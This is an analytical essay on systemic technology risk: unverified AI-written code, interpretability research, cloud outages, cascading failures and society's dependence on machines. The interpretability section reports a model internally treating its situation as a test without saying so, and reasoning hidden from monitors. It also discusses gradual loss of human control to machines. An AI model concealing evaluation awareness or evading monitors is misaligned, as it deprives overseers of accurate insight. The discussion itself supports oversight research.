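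Most pairs of parts never affect each other, and good designers try to keep it that way. If they divide 1,000 parts into 100 modules of ten, with fixed connections between modules, they have to check 4,500 pairs of parts inside the modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, which is less than 2% of the original number. However, this works only if the modules can't affect each other in any other way. CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025) describes a failure in 2007, when twelve F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan crossed the International Date Line. An unexpected software condition crashed an on-board computer, and the aircraft lost critical navigation, fuel and communication systems. An engineer checking the fuel system would have had little reason to test it against a change of date.

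The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain hidden faults. They keep running because they have backups and because people work around the faults, and a disaster happens only when several faults combine. Each fault can therefore seem minor. In an invented example, a hospital has five independent checks on each prescription, and each check misses one error in ten, so one error in 100,000 gets past them all. If every check gets slightly worse and misses two in ten, 32 in 100,000 get through, even though each check still catches most errors.

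Cook concludes that investigators are wrong to look for a single root cause, and that the remedies they add after an accident usually make the system more complex. His treatise lists 18 short claims with almost no data, and the one about root causes goes too far. Accidents have several causes, but some are much easier to remove than others. Boeing would probably have prevented both 737 MAX crashes if it had made MCAS compare the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors from the start.

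His observation that workers continuously create safety is more useful for judging automation. A nurse who knows that one pump gives false readings checks it twice, but may never write down the second check. An engineer who automates the job from the written procedure then leaves that check out.

### Producing code faster than anyone can understand it

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and three partner agencies define software understanding as the ability to verify that a system works, is safe and is secure in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. They argue that developers build software far faster than they can understand it, because for decades companies and governments have invested more in producing software than in analysing it. The people who run critical systems therefore rely on suppliers' assurances, lists of a program's components, and monitoring of the software in use. The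 agencies consider these measures helpful but insufficient.

The agencies' report calls for government action and does not measure the gap. Some of its examples are weak evidence. The attackers who caused the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in 2021 got in with a stolen password, so better analysis of the pipeline's software would not necessarily have stopped them. A government audit that the agencies cite is stronger evidence. It found that the US Defense Department probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in its weapon systems, because its testing was limited.

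The agencies hope to close the gap partly with formal methods, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about a program. A routine that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. A proof can cover all of them at once. Sandia National Laboratories' *The National Need for Software Understanding* (2025) describes a workshop where most of the experts thought that tools for understanding software could become 10 to 100 times better, and that the main obstacles weren't technical.

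A proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Engineers could have proved that MCAS lowered the aircraft's nose whenever its sensor reported a high angle of attack, and the aircraft would still have crashed. Bloomfield (2026) similarly argues in *Understanding* that even with proven software, people need to know whether the model behind the proof fits the real world.

AI has made code much cheaper to produce, and many programmers do not always check what it writes. In January 2026 Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. They estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42% of the code they submitted. Although 96% did not fully trust such code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before submitting it. Sonar benefits from concern about unchecked code, and people may misreport their own habits. The figures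 also don't measure how carefully the 48% checked.

Writing code faster doesn't give people more time to review it. A reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour for six hours a day covers 1,800 lines, so a team whose AI tools produce 10,000 lines a day would need between five and six full-time reviewers. The likely result is what researchers call epistemic debt, which Bloomfield describes as a growing stock of working functions that people don't understand well enough to correct and maintain. AI tools can also help check code. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a page by the AI company's security researchers, reports that language models are making formal verification feasible on a much larger scale.

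Reviewers may also overestimate what they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Bloomfield worries that reviewers will make the same mistake with fluent AI-written documents, and proposes that everyone who approves a critical system should first explain in writing what they understand about it. This would expose reviewers who had only skimmed the evidence, unless they had an AI write the explanation.

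### Models whose workings nobody wrote

Before machine learning was common, a Eurozine essayist wrote a program to spot spammers on Twitter. It checked, for example, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 posts contained a link. The program added a point for each "yes", subtracted one for each "no", and counted an account with three points as a spammer. Anyone who can read the code can see the rule and dispute it.

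In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples, and a training procedure adjusts the weight of each feature until the program can tell spam accounts from ordinary ones. A large language model has billions of these weights. Its developers can print every one and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of the company's research on this problem, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

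Interpretability is the field that studies how AI models work internally. Its most ambitious goal was to break a model into understandable components and describe how they interact. Researchers soon found neurons, the model's basic units, that seemed to do unrelated jobs. A famous one in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that models with too few neurons pack unrelated ideas into the same ones, so researchers trained additional models to separate those ideas.

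The two best-known teams have since moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's team turned to solving specific safety problems during 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the need for practical tools has become more urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems.

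Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has been more successful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description must contain information about the original. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

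However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. The second copy might recover information from the choice of words, even if a human reader would take those words to mean something else. An earlier program that identified birds in photographs had a worse version of this problem. Its explanations cited features such as a yellow body and a black crown, but a separate system wrote those explanations after receiving the bird's name. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

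Nick Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, and that a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs usually grew out of one another. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, someone who knows what each neuron does must still work out how neurons act together, and a million neurons have about 500 billion pairs.

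### Nobody can make a pencil either

Some economists would find this ignorance unsurprising, since no one has ever understood a whole economy and economies mostly work. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs exists only in scattered pieces, which no central planner could collect. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without having to know why. In *I, Pencil* (1958), Leonard Read traces a pencil back to the loggers who cut the cedar and the miners who dig the graphite, and argues that no single person knows how to make one.

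Much of this applies to machines. A programmer needs to know what a library does but not how it does it, just as a pencil factory can buy graphite without learning to mine it. The people closest to a machine, like the nurse with the unreliable pump, also know things that no central office could record. The tin price works as negative feedback, because a shortage raises the price, which reduces demand and encourages more mining.

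But the tin market has weeks or months to adjust, and a manufacturer who misjudges a shortage can usually correct the mistake, whereas the Spanish grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Tin users also respond to a shortage in different ways, by switching to aluminium, paying the higher price or waiting. Many of the roughly 60 data centres that disconnected together in Virginia in 2024 used similar settings. Prices also stop carrying new information when sellers act only on the price, as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

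There is also somebody who understands each step of making a pencil. The miner knows mining and the logger knows trees. For an abandoned piece of code there may be no such person, and for the inner workings of a language model there has never been one. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who wants one mind to grasp the whole system, but it is much less reassuring about a fast system with identical parts, some of which nobody understands.

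### Can a good organisation prevent the accident?

From the mid-1980s a group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, questioned Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in tightly coupled, complex systems. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and other organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest.

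On a carrier, aircraft may land about a minute apart on a crowded, moving deck, with a young crew that changes constantly. The researchers found habits that helped explain the good record. Crews train all the time and check one another's work. When the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even junior sailors can stop a landing. In one often-told case, a seaman on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman in a ceremony.

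Weick and Roberts argued in 1993 that safety on an aircraft carrier's flight deck depended on each person paying attention to how their work fitted with everyone else's, and did not require anyone to understand the whole operation. This resembles Hayek's division of knowledge, but the crew coordinate by watching and talking to each other, not by responding to prices.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, supported Perrow's view with evidence from American nuclear weapons. Sagan had expected the high-reliability researchers to be right about these weapons, which had never gone off by accident, but he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong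 alarm sound, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off. The alarm system was meant as a safeguard, but it created a new danger.

An accident-free record can't settle the dispute, because Perrow never said that such accidents would be frequent. Like the payments company's five-year trial, the record can easily be too short to include a rare failure. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, which is far too high for nuclear weapons, an organisation still has a 74% chance of going 30 years without one.

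The two schools may also have studied different kinds of system. Critics argue that air traffic control and carrier landings are less tightly coupled than a reactor, because a controller can keep aircraft further apart and a pilot can abort a landing and try again. La Porte denied claiming that good organisation could prevent every accident. The evidence supports a position between the two. Good habits reduce accidents where people have time to notice a problem and stop, but the carrier studies provide little evidence about systems in which a machine acts within milliseconds.

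People can still learn from a fast system's near misses afterwards, if someone reports them. Sagan found that military organisations often had reasons to play down their near misses. American aviation deals with this by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

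## How one fault spreads through shared suppliers and linked networks

An airline, a hospital and a bank can all stop working in the same hour because they run the same program. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many units at once because they share a component. It undermines the usual protection against breakdowns, keeping a spare.

Suppose a clinic has two computers, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if 5% of each computer's failures come from software they both run, they fail together about once in 55 years. The second computer is still worth having, but a clinic that assumed the failures were independent would overestimate its protection by a factor of 50.

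### One file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Attackers change their methods quickly, so the company regularly sends customers small files of new detection rules. In 2024 customers had little control over when Falcon started using them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mistake the company made in February 2024, when it introduced a new type of rule for its Falcon security software. Rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about how programs exchange messages, but Falcon supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the rules used in testing and in the first months after release accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look it up.

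On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that required a particular value in the 21st item of a list. The list had only 20 items, so Falcon, the company's security software, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for a list of 21 items.

When an ordinary program crashes, the rest of the computer usually keeps working, but part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine. That part loads early during start-up so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. The faulty file was still on the disk, so many machines crashed again at each restart before they could download a correction. A technician usually had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician first had to find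 its recovery key.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare among the services affected. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

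By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. Reaching that point took ten days, although the mistake had lasted only a little over an hour, because people had to do the repairs. If a technician spends 15 minutes on each machine, an employer with 10,000 crashed machines needs 2,500 hours of work, or about eight working days for a team of 40. Such an employer normally has enough technicians for a few broken computers a day, and it couldn't easily borrow more because other organisations needed theirs at the same time.

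### The address record that two programs erased

Amazon Web Services rents computers and software to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in its northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services also use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. These addresses change too often for people to update by hand, so Amazon had automated the work.

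AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the automation worked. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines DNS should send traffic to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran in separate locations and applied the plans. If one copy failed, the other two could continue.

That night one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that was now out of date. At the same moment the faster Enactor was deleting old plans, including the one that had just come into force. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses, and none of the Enactors could repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

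Each program worked as its designers intended. The slow Enactor's error was to act on outdated information. Running three copies protected Amazon against the loss of one, but it also allowed two of them to interfere with each other.

DynamoDB was working again by 2:40 a.m., less than three hours after the fault began, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. AWS keeps a kind of lease on each physical server in its rental service, EC2, and uses DynamoDB to renew it. Many of these expired during the night. When the database came back, the renewal program had so many to process that new leases expired before it finished them, so it had to start those again. The engineers had no prepared procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting the renewal program's machines, which cleared its queue.

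Another automatic safeguard then made things worse. AWS tests its equipment continuously and stops sending traffic to anything that seems faulty. That morning it was testing new virtual computers before their network settings had arrived, so it took healthy equipment out of service. Engineers got the capacity back by switching off part of the safeguard.

SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that virtual computers already running in EC2 kept working, but users of ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat and Venmo lost access. For about an hour and a half, users of Amazon's Redshift database anywhere in the world also could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but an account check there received bad data and blocked customers trying to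 report problems.

In February 2026, automatic clean-up also caused a large outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a program meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all blocks. It withdrew about 1,100 before engineers stopped it.

### A day without email

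Haranas's list begins with Microsoft's outage of November 2026, which was probably the year's most serious comparable failure. It began in the gateway servers that pass users' requests to Microsoft 365, whose office services include email and the messaging program Teams. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) describes a defect in a July update that could make these servers lock up under heavy load. Microsoft had rolled out the update over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months. Its lab tests had mostly used machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe.

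On 12 November an automatic system moved Teams traffic from an alternative gateway to the one that also handled email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16% more work. The preliminary report attributes the missing capacity to an unrelated issue, while Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), which replaced it five days later, attributes it to planned maintenance. When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to lock up. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect.

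Automatic systems redirected users to the servers that still worked, which then locked up too, much as overloaded power lines trip one after another. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft divides its servers into separate groups to contain such failures, but another fault let this failure spread between them. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, so engineers had to take large groups offline, correct the software and bring them back slowly.

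Most email users lost access for up to 23 hours and 50 minutes. Hundreds of British hospitals, general practices and community services had problems, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some cancelled operations, some staff kept records on paper, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that 15 guests were injured at a German theme park hotel.

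Other organisations could work around the outage. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that the UK Supreme Court could not receive email but its online portal and contact forms still worked, and that a Toronto hospital network said patient care was unaffected. The damage depended as much on an organisation's alternatives to email as on how long its email was down.

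### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) uses this mutual dependence as an example. When one power station fails, the computers it supplies stop working. Other power stations that rely on those computers then shut down, and the failures keep spreading between the two networks until more than half the system has no power.

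Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues (2009) worked out in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* how much damage two networks that depend on each other can take. They started from a standard result for a single, very large network whose nodes are linked at random, with k links each on average. Some nodes are destroyed at random, and a share p survives. A surviving node works only if it is still connected to the network's main cluster. Each survivor has about kp surviving neighbours. If kp is below 1, chains of links soon end and the network breaks into fragments, so the critical value of p is 1/k.

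Let P be the share of all the original nodes that still work. A node has no link to any of them with probability e^(−kP), so

P = p · (1 − e^(−kP)).

Now take two such networks and pair each node with a partner in the other, so that neither works without its partner. A node then has to be connected to the main cluster in its own network, and its partner has to be connected in the other. The bracket therefore appears twice:

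P = p · (1 − e^(−kP))².

This equation has a solution above zero only if p is at least 2.455/k. (The abstract of the 2009 version gives 2.445.) When k is 4, a single network breaks up once fewer than 25% of its nodes survive the initial damage, but the pair breaks up once fewer than 61% survive.

| Nodes that survive the initial damage | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
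|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually, which gives its operators some warning. In the linked pair, the working share falls from 37% to zero when the initial damage increases by one percentage point. The drop is sudden because the equation squares the bracket. If P were very small but above zero, the bracket would be about kP and the right side about p · k² · P², which is far smaller than P. The two sides couldn't be equal, so the working share can't shrink gradually to zero.

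Buldyrev and colleagues also found that an uneven distribution of links makes a single network more resistant to random damage but makes a pair of dependent networks more vulnerable. A single network with a few highly connected hubs holds up well because most random failures miss the hubs. In a dependent pair, a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner in the other network, and it fails when that partner does.

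The 61% figure is not a forecast for any country's infrastructure, because the model's assumptions are harsh. Every node depends on a partner, any node outside the main cluster stops at once, and nobody repairs anything. Real power stations can supply an isolated area, and data centres have batteries and generators. Real networks are also not random, since their designers put extra links where a failure would do the most harm.

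Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin showed in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual when few enough nodes depend on the other network. If only half the nodes in each network have a partner and k is 4, the same reasoning gives a gradual decline, and the damaged network breaks up at about 28%, close to the 25% for a network on its own. The 2020 review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* also lists work on "reinforced" nodes, which have their own backup supply and can keep their neighbours working. Xin Yuan and colleagues calculated in 2017 that reinforcing about 18% of the nodes would prevent a sudden collapse in two dependent random networks. A country can therefore remove much of this danger without making every part independent.

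### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic, although they run on batteries and the power cut didn't stop them directly. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for staff to confirm its assessment of the situation. So many cars did this at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited where they were.

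Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five. If a power cut raises the number to 40, then after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait another half hour for an answer. The company has plenty of staff to help the occasional car at separate junctions. But the power cut left hundreds of cars needing help for the same reason at the same time, so the human fallback had a common-mode failure of its own.

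This incident was small, and the cars depended only partly on the grid, which did not depend on them. It still shows a link that a diagram of the power network would leave out. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, which leaves more of the decision to the machine.

### Why sensible choices add up to a shared risk

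Suppose ten hospitals in a region each need a system for patient records. A small supplier's system fails on four days a year, and a large supplier's fails on one. Each hospital sensibly picks the large supplier, and the total days without records across the ten hospitals fall from 40 a year to 10.

But the hospitals also rely on one another. If one or two go down, the others can take their patients. Three or more go down on the same day about once in 18 years if they use ten small suppliers that fail independently, but all ten go down together once a year if they share one large supplier.

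No hospital can solve this problem alone. A hospital that returns to a small supplier has four bad days a year instead of one, and the other nine hospitals still fail together. It would be open when the region needs it most, but most of that benefit would go to other hospitals' patients, while it alone would have the three extra bad days. Financial firms face the same problem as they rely more on a few cloud and AI companies, a trend the Bank of England's survey measured.

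Defenders of large suppliers reply that these fail less often than small ones, which is plausible because they can afford specialists, spare sites and constant monitoring. The email users who lost almost a full day in November 2026 were without service for only about 0.3% of the year, and many small organisations with their own servers would probably do worse. Small suppliers may also rent their computers from the same few cloud companies, in which case choosing among them adds less variety than it seems to.

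The reply is convincing where losses add up. If ten film services fail together, the harm is roughly ten times that of one failure. The reply is much weaker where customers rely on one another as backup. In the hospital example, the large supplier is already four times as reliable as the small ones, but it would have to fail no more than once in 18 years for a regional crisis to be as rare as before.

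### Slower updates and second suppliers

A fault shared by many machines often arrives in an update, so a supplier can send each update to a few machines first and wait to see whether they fail. CrowdStrike now does this with its detection rules and gives customers more control over when they receive them. If it had first sent the faulty file of July 2024 to 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. However, releasing updates in stages leaves the remaining machines unprotected against new attacks for longer.

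Staged updates catch only faults that appear during the rollout. Microsoft's defect went undetected through a rollout of several weeks and then stayed dormant for months. By the time it appeared, engineers could not quickly reverse the change with their usual tools. Testing on the newest and busiest machines might have revealed it. Another safeguard limits how much an automatic process can change at once, whatever the reason for the change. AWS is adding such a limit to the system that removed healthy equipment, though the system may then sometimes remove faulty equipment too slowly.

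InfoQ (2025) reported that the AWS outage started a debate about spare capacity, using several regions and leaving the public cloud. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach those copies, although they fell out of sync with the tables in Virginia. A second supplier gives better protection because it has different code and engineers. But the customer then has to keep two sets of data consistent, train staff on both systems and often give up features that only one offers.

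A second supplier also needs enough spare capacity for every customer who might switch to it. Suppose one cloud company serves 40% of a market and a rival serves 25%, with 70% of its equipment in use. If the larger company fails, the rival can take on only about a quarter of the failed company's customers. Microsoft had two gateway systems of different design for safety, but moving Teams to the one that handled email helped bring that gateway down. Email could not move to the other gateway because there was too much of it.

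The UK's health service already has some variety in its suppliers. England, Scotland and Wales have contracts with Microsoft, while Northern Ireland buys its systems separately and does not mainly rely on the company (Lowden and Pye, 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*).

### Separate backups

A cheaper option is a simple backup for only the most urgent work, such as paper forms, a telephone list or a local copy of tomorrow's appointments. Above all, the backup needs to share as little as possible with the system it replaces. A hospital that stores its emergency telephone numbers in its email system has no backup when email fails. A siren wired directly to a chlorine sensor would work even if Microsoft's services failed.

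Staff have to practise with such a backup, and each exercise takes time from patients or customers. Backup equipment can also fail just as it takes over. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centres. Haranas reports that a misconfigured automatic controller contributed to the outage that followed, and that Google's services had problems for about six hours. Customers included HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail.

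### Rules for critical suppliers to finance

Since no single bank can see how many others use the same supplier, financial regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to assess how dependent they are on each technology supplier and to plan how they would leave those that support important functions. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, inspect it, recommend changes and fine it for withholding information. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

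Britain's rules also took effect in January 2025. They let regulators demand information, incident reports and tests from suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any.

Both sets of rules leave banks responsible for their own arrangements. The inspections, tests and paperwork add costs, which suppliers may pass on to customers. Neither set of rules limits how many banks can use one supplier. Inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden defect that the supplier's own tests missed, and Microsoft had been on the EU's list for a year when its gateways failed.

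Supervisors could do more about recovery by requiring suppliers to rehearse a restart after a total failure. In the AWS outage, the original fault lasted less than three hours, but the rest of the disruption lasted more than 11 hours. Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for a failure on that scale either. However, the finance rules would benefit hospitals and courts only indirectly, because supervisors assess suppliers by their importance to banks and insurers.

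## Whether less need for human skill makes society dependent

The European rules that require banks to plan how to leave a technology supplier assume that leaving is possible. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, suggested in 1863 that people could no longer give up their machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he proposed destroying every machine immediately. If readers thought this impossible, he wrote, that only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

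### Butler, Forster and Wiener

Butler's letter is partly a joke about evolution, but he saw that people and machines depend on each other. Because people build, fuel and repair machines, he thought machines would fare at least as badly without people as people would without their animals. He expected this to change only if machines could reproduce by themselves, and he thought people would gladly help them do it.

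In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler describes a country that followed his advice, and gives its writers two arguments that people still make. A scholar persuades the country to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. He reckons that if humanity lost all its machines and all knowledge of mechanics, it would die out within six weeks. Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has a longer arm.

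E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines how such dependence might end. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and company. Hardly anyone wants to visit the surface, so the authorities abolish the respirators needed to go there. Each engineer has mastered part of the Machine's instructions, but nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault and the bath water starts to smell, people complain at first, then get used to it. Eventually the committee in charge of repairs admits that its own equipment needs repair, and the Machine stops, leaving the people underground to die in the dark.

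People can compare real systems with the sequence of events in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", although a story isn't evidence. The characters first give up their fallback, because keeping it seems pointless while everything still works. Then their standards fall, so faults no longer alarm them. The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that their mistake was adapting to a single narrow and unreliable way of living, rather than adapting to the Machine at all. They could not adapt again when that way of living changed. On her reading, the danger comes from having no alternative, so a society that kept one could use machines heavily and avoid it.

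In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of machines without losing any skill. A machine can act so fast that people understand what it did only after it has finished, when it is too late for their criticism to help. He compared the person in charge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't feel the position of his limbs. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who could have switched the machines off at any time but learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

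Wiener also compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have dominated less intelligent masters. He thought no slave could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He took Butler's prediction seriously but did not consider it inevitable. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". His remedy was for people's understanding of machines to improve as fast as the machines did, but in software, at least, understanding has not kept up.

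### Kaczynski's version

The best-known statement of the argument is by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. Joy (2000) quoted it in full in *Why the future doesn't need us*. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and he called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he thought the reasoning still needed an answer. He was right to separate the two, because Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether his premises are true. Butler had also made much of the same argument more than a century earlier.

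The passage describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. People never vote to give up power, and no machine seizes it. But the decisions that keep society running gradually become too complex for people to make. By then people can't just switch off the machines, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the other outcome, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work, which leaves everyone else at the elite's mercy.

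Joy put his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis, thinking mainly of Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He may well be right, but the characters in Forster's story also got used to bath water that smelled. Gradual change gives people time to object only if they can still tell that something has become worse.

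### The argument step by step

Some steps in the argument have much better support than others.

| Step | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machines decide better, so people delegate | Automatic braking and newer airliners have fewer crashes, though trading firms also delegate because their rivals do | Well supported for particular tasks |
| Skills and other fallbacks decay | Pilots navigated badly without their computer and accountants could not work without their software, but studies of doctors conflict | Supported in some jobs |
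| Taking the decisions back costs more each year | The accounting firm had serious trouble when it withdrew its software, but nobody has tracked such costs over time | Plausible, with little evidence |
| People keep the formal right to decide but can't use it | FirstEnergy's operators had full authority in 2003 but no working alarm | True of one control room for a few hours, conjecture for a society |
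| The loss becomes general and permanent | None so far | Conjecture |

Kaczynski's argument also depends on the unstated assumption that people won't respond as their position gets worse. They often do respond once an accident exposes a weakness. Aviation authorities rewrote the rules on collision warnings after Überlingen, and the experts who investigated the Spanish blackout asked for regular tests of how to restart the grid. Dependence is most likely to grow unnoticed where failures are too rare to prompt such responses, or where people can't see the failures.

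Kaczynski's argument is also weak because it treats switching off as all or nothing. Switching off every power station would kill many people too, yet governments still close individual stations, replace them and change the rules they run under. A society could be unable to live without machines in general and still be free to reject any particular one. To show that it had lost control, someone would have to show that it could no longer make these smaller changes either.

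### Who depends on whom

In the first of Kaczynski's two outcomes, people come to rely on machines, and in the second, employers and governments stop relying on people. Both can happen at once, but they shift power in different ways.

People relied on one another long before automation. In *Division of Labor, Introduction*, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim asked why individuals were becoming more independent while also depending more on society. In *Division of Labor, Book 1*, part of a work he completed in 1893, he answered that people's jobs were becoming more specialised. Shared beliefs hold a society together when everyone lives and works alike. People who specialise are free to differ from their neighbours but can't do without them, and even the central body that regulates such a society depends on the other parts.

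Durkheim described mutual dependence. A town needs its bakers, and the bakers need customers and a miller. If the bakery's owner installs machines that work without bakers, the town still needs bread, but the owner no longer needs the bakers.

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, explains why this matters. He argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person, and he defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. That power equals B's dependence on A:

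P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide, and less as B finds other ways to get it. Emerson did not specify an exact formula, but a simple measure is what each side would lose if the relationship ended.

Suppose a typesetter earns £600 a week and could earn £550 elsewhere. If the typesetter left, the printing firm would lose £200 a week until it trained a replacement, while the typesetter would lose only £50, so the typesetter is in a good position to ask for a raise. Then the whole industry buys machines that almost anyone can operate. The firm would now lose only £10 a week if the typesetter left, while the typesetter would lose £200, because the best job elsewhere pays £400. The typesetter is as skilled as before but has lost nearly all power over the firm.

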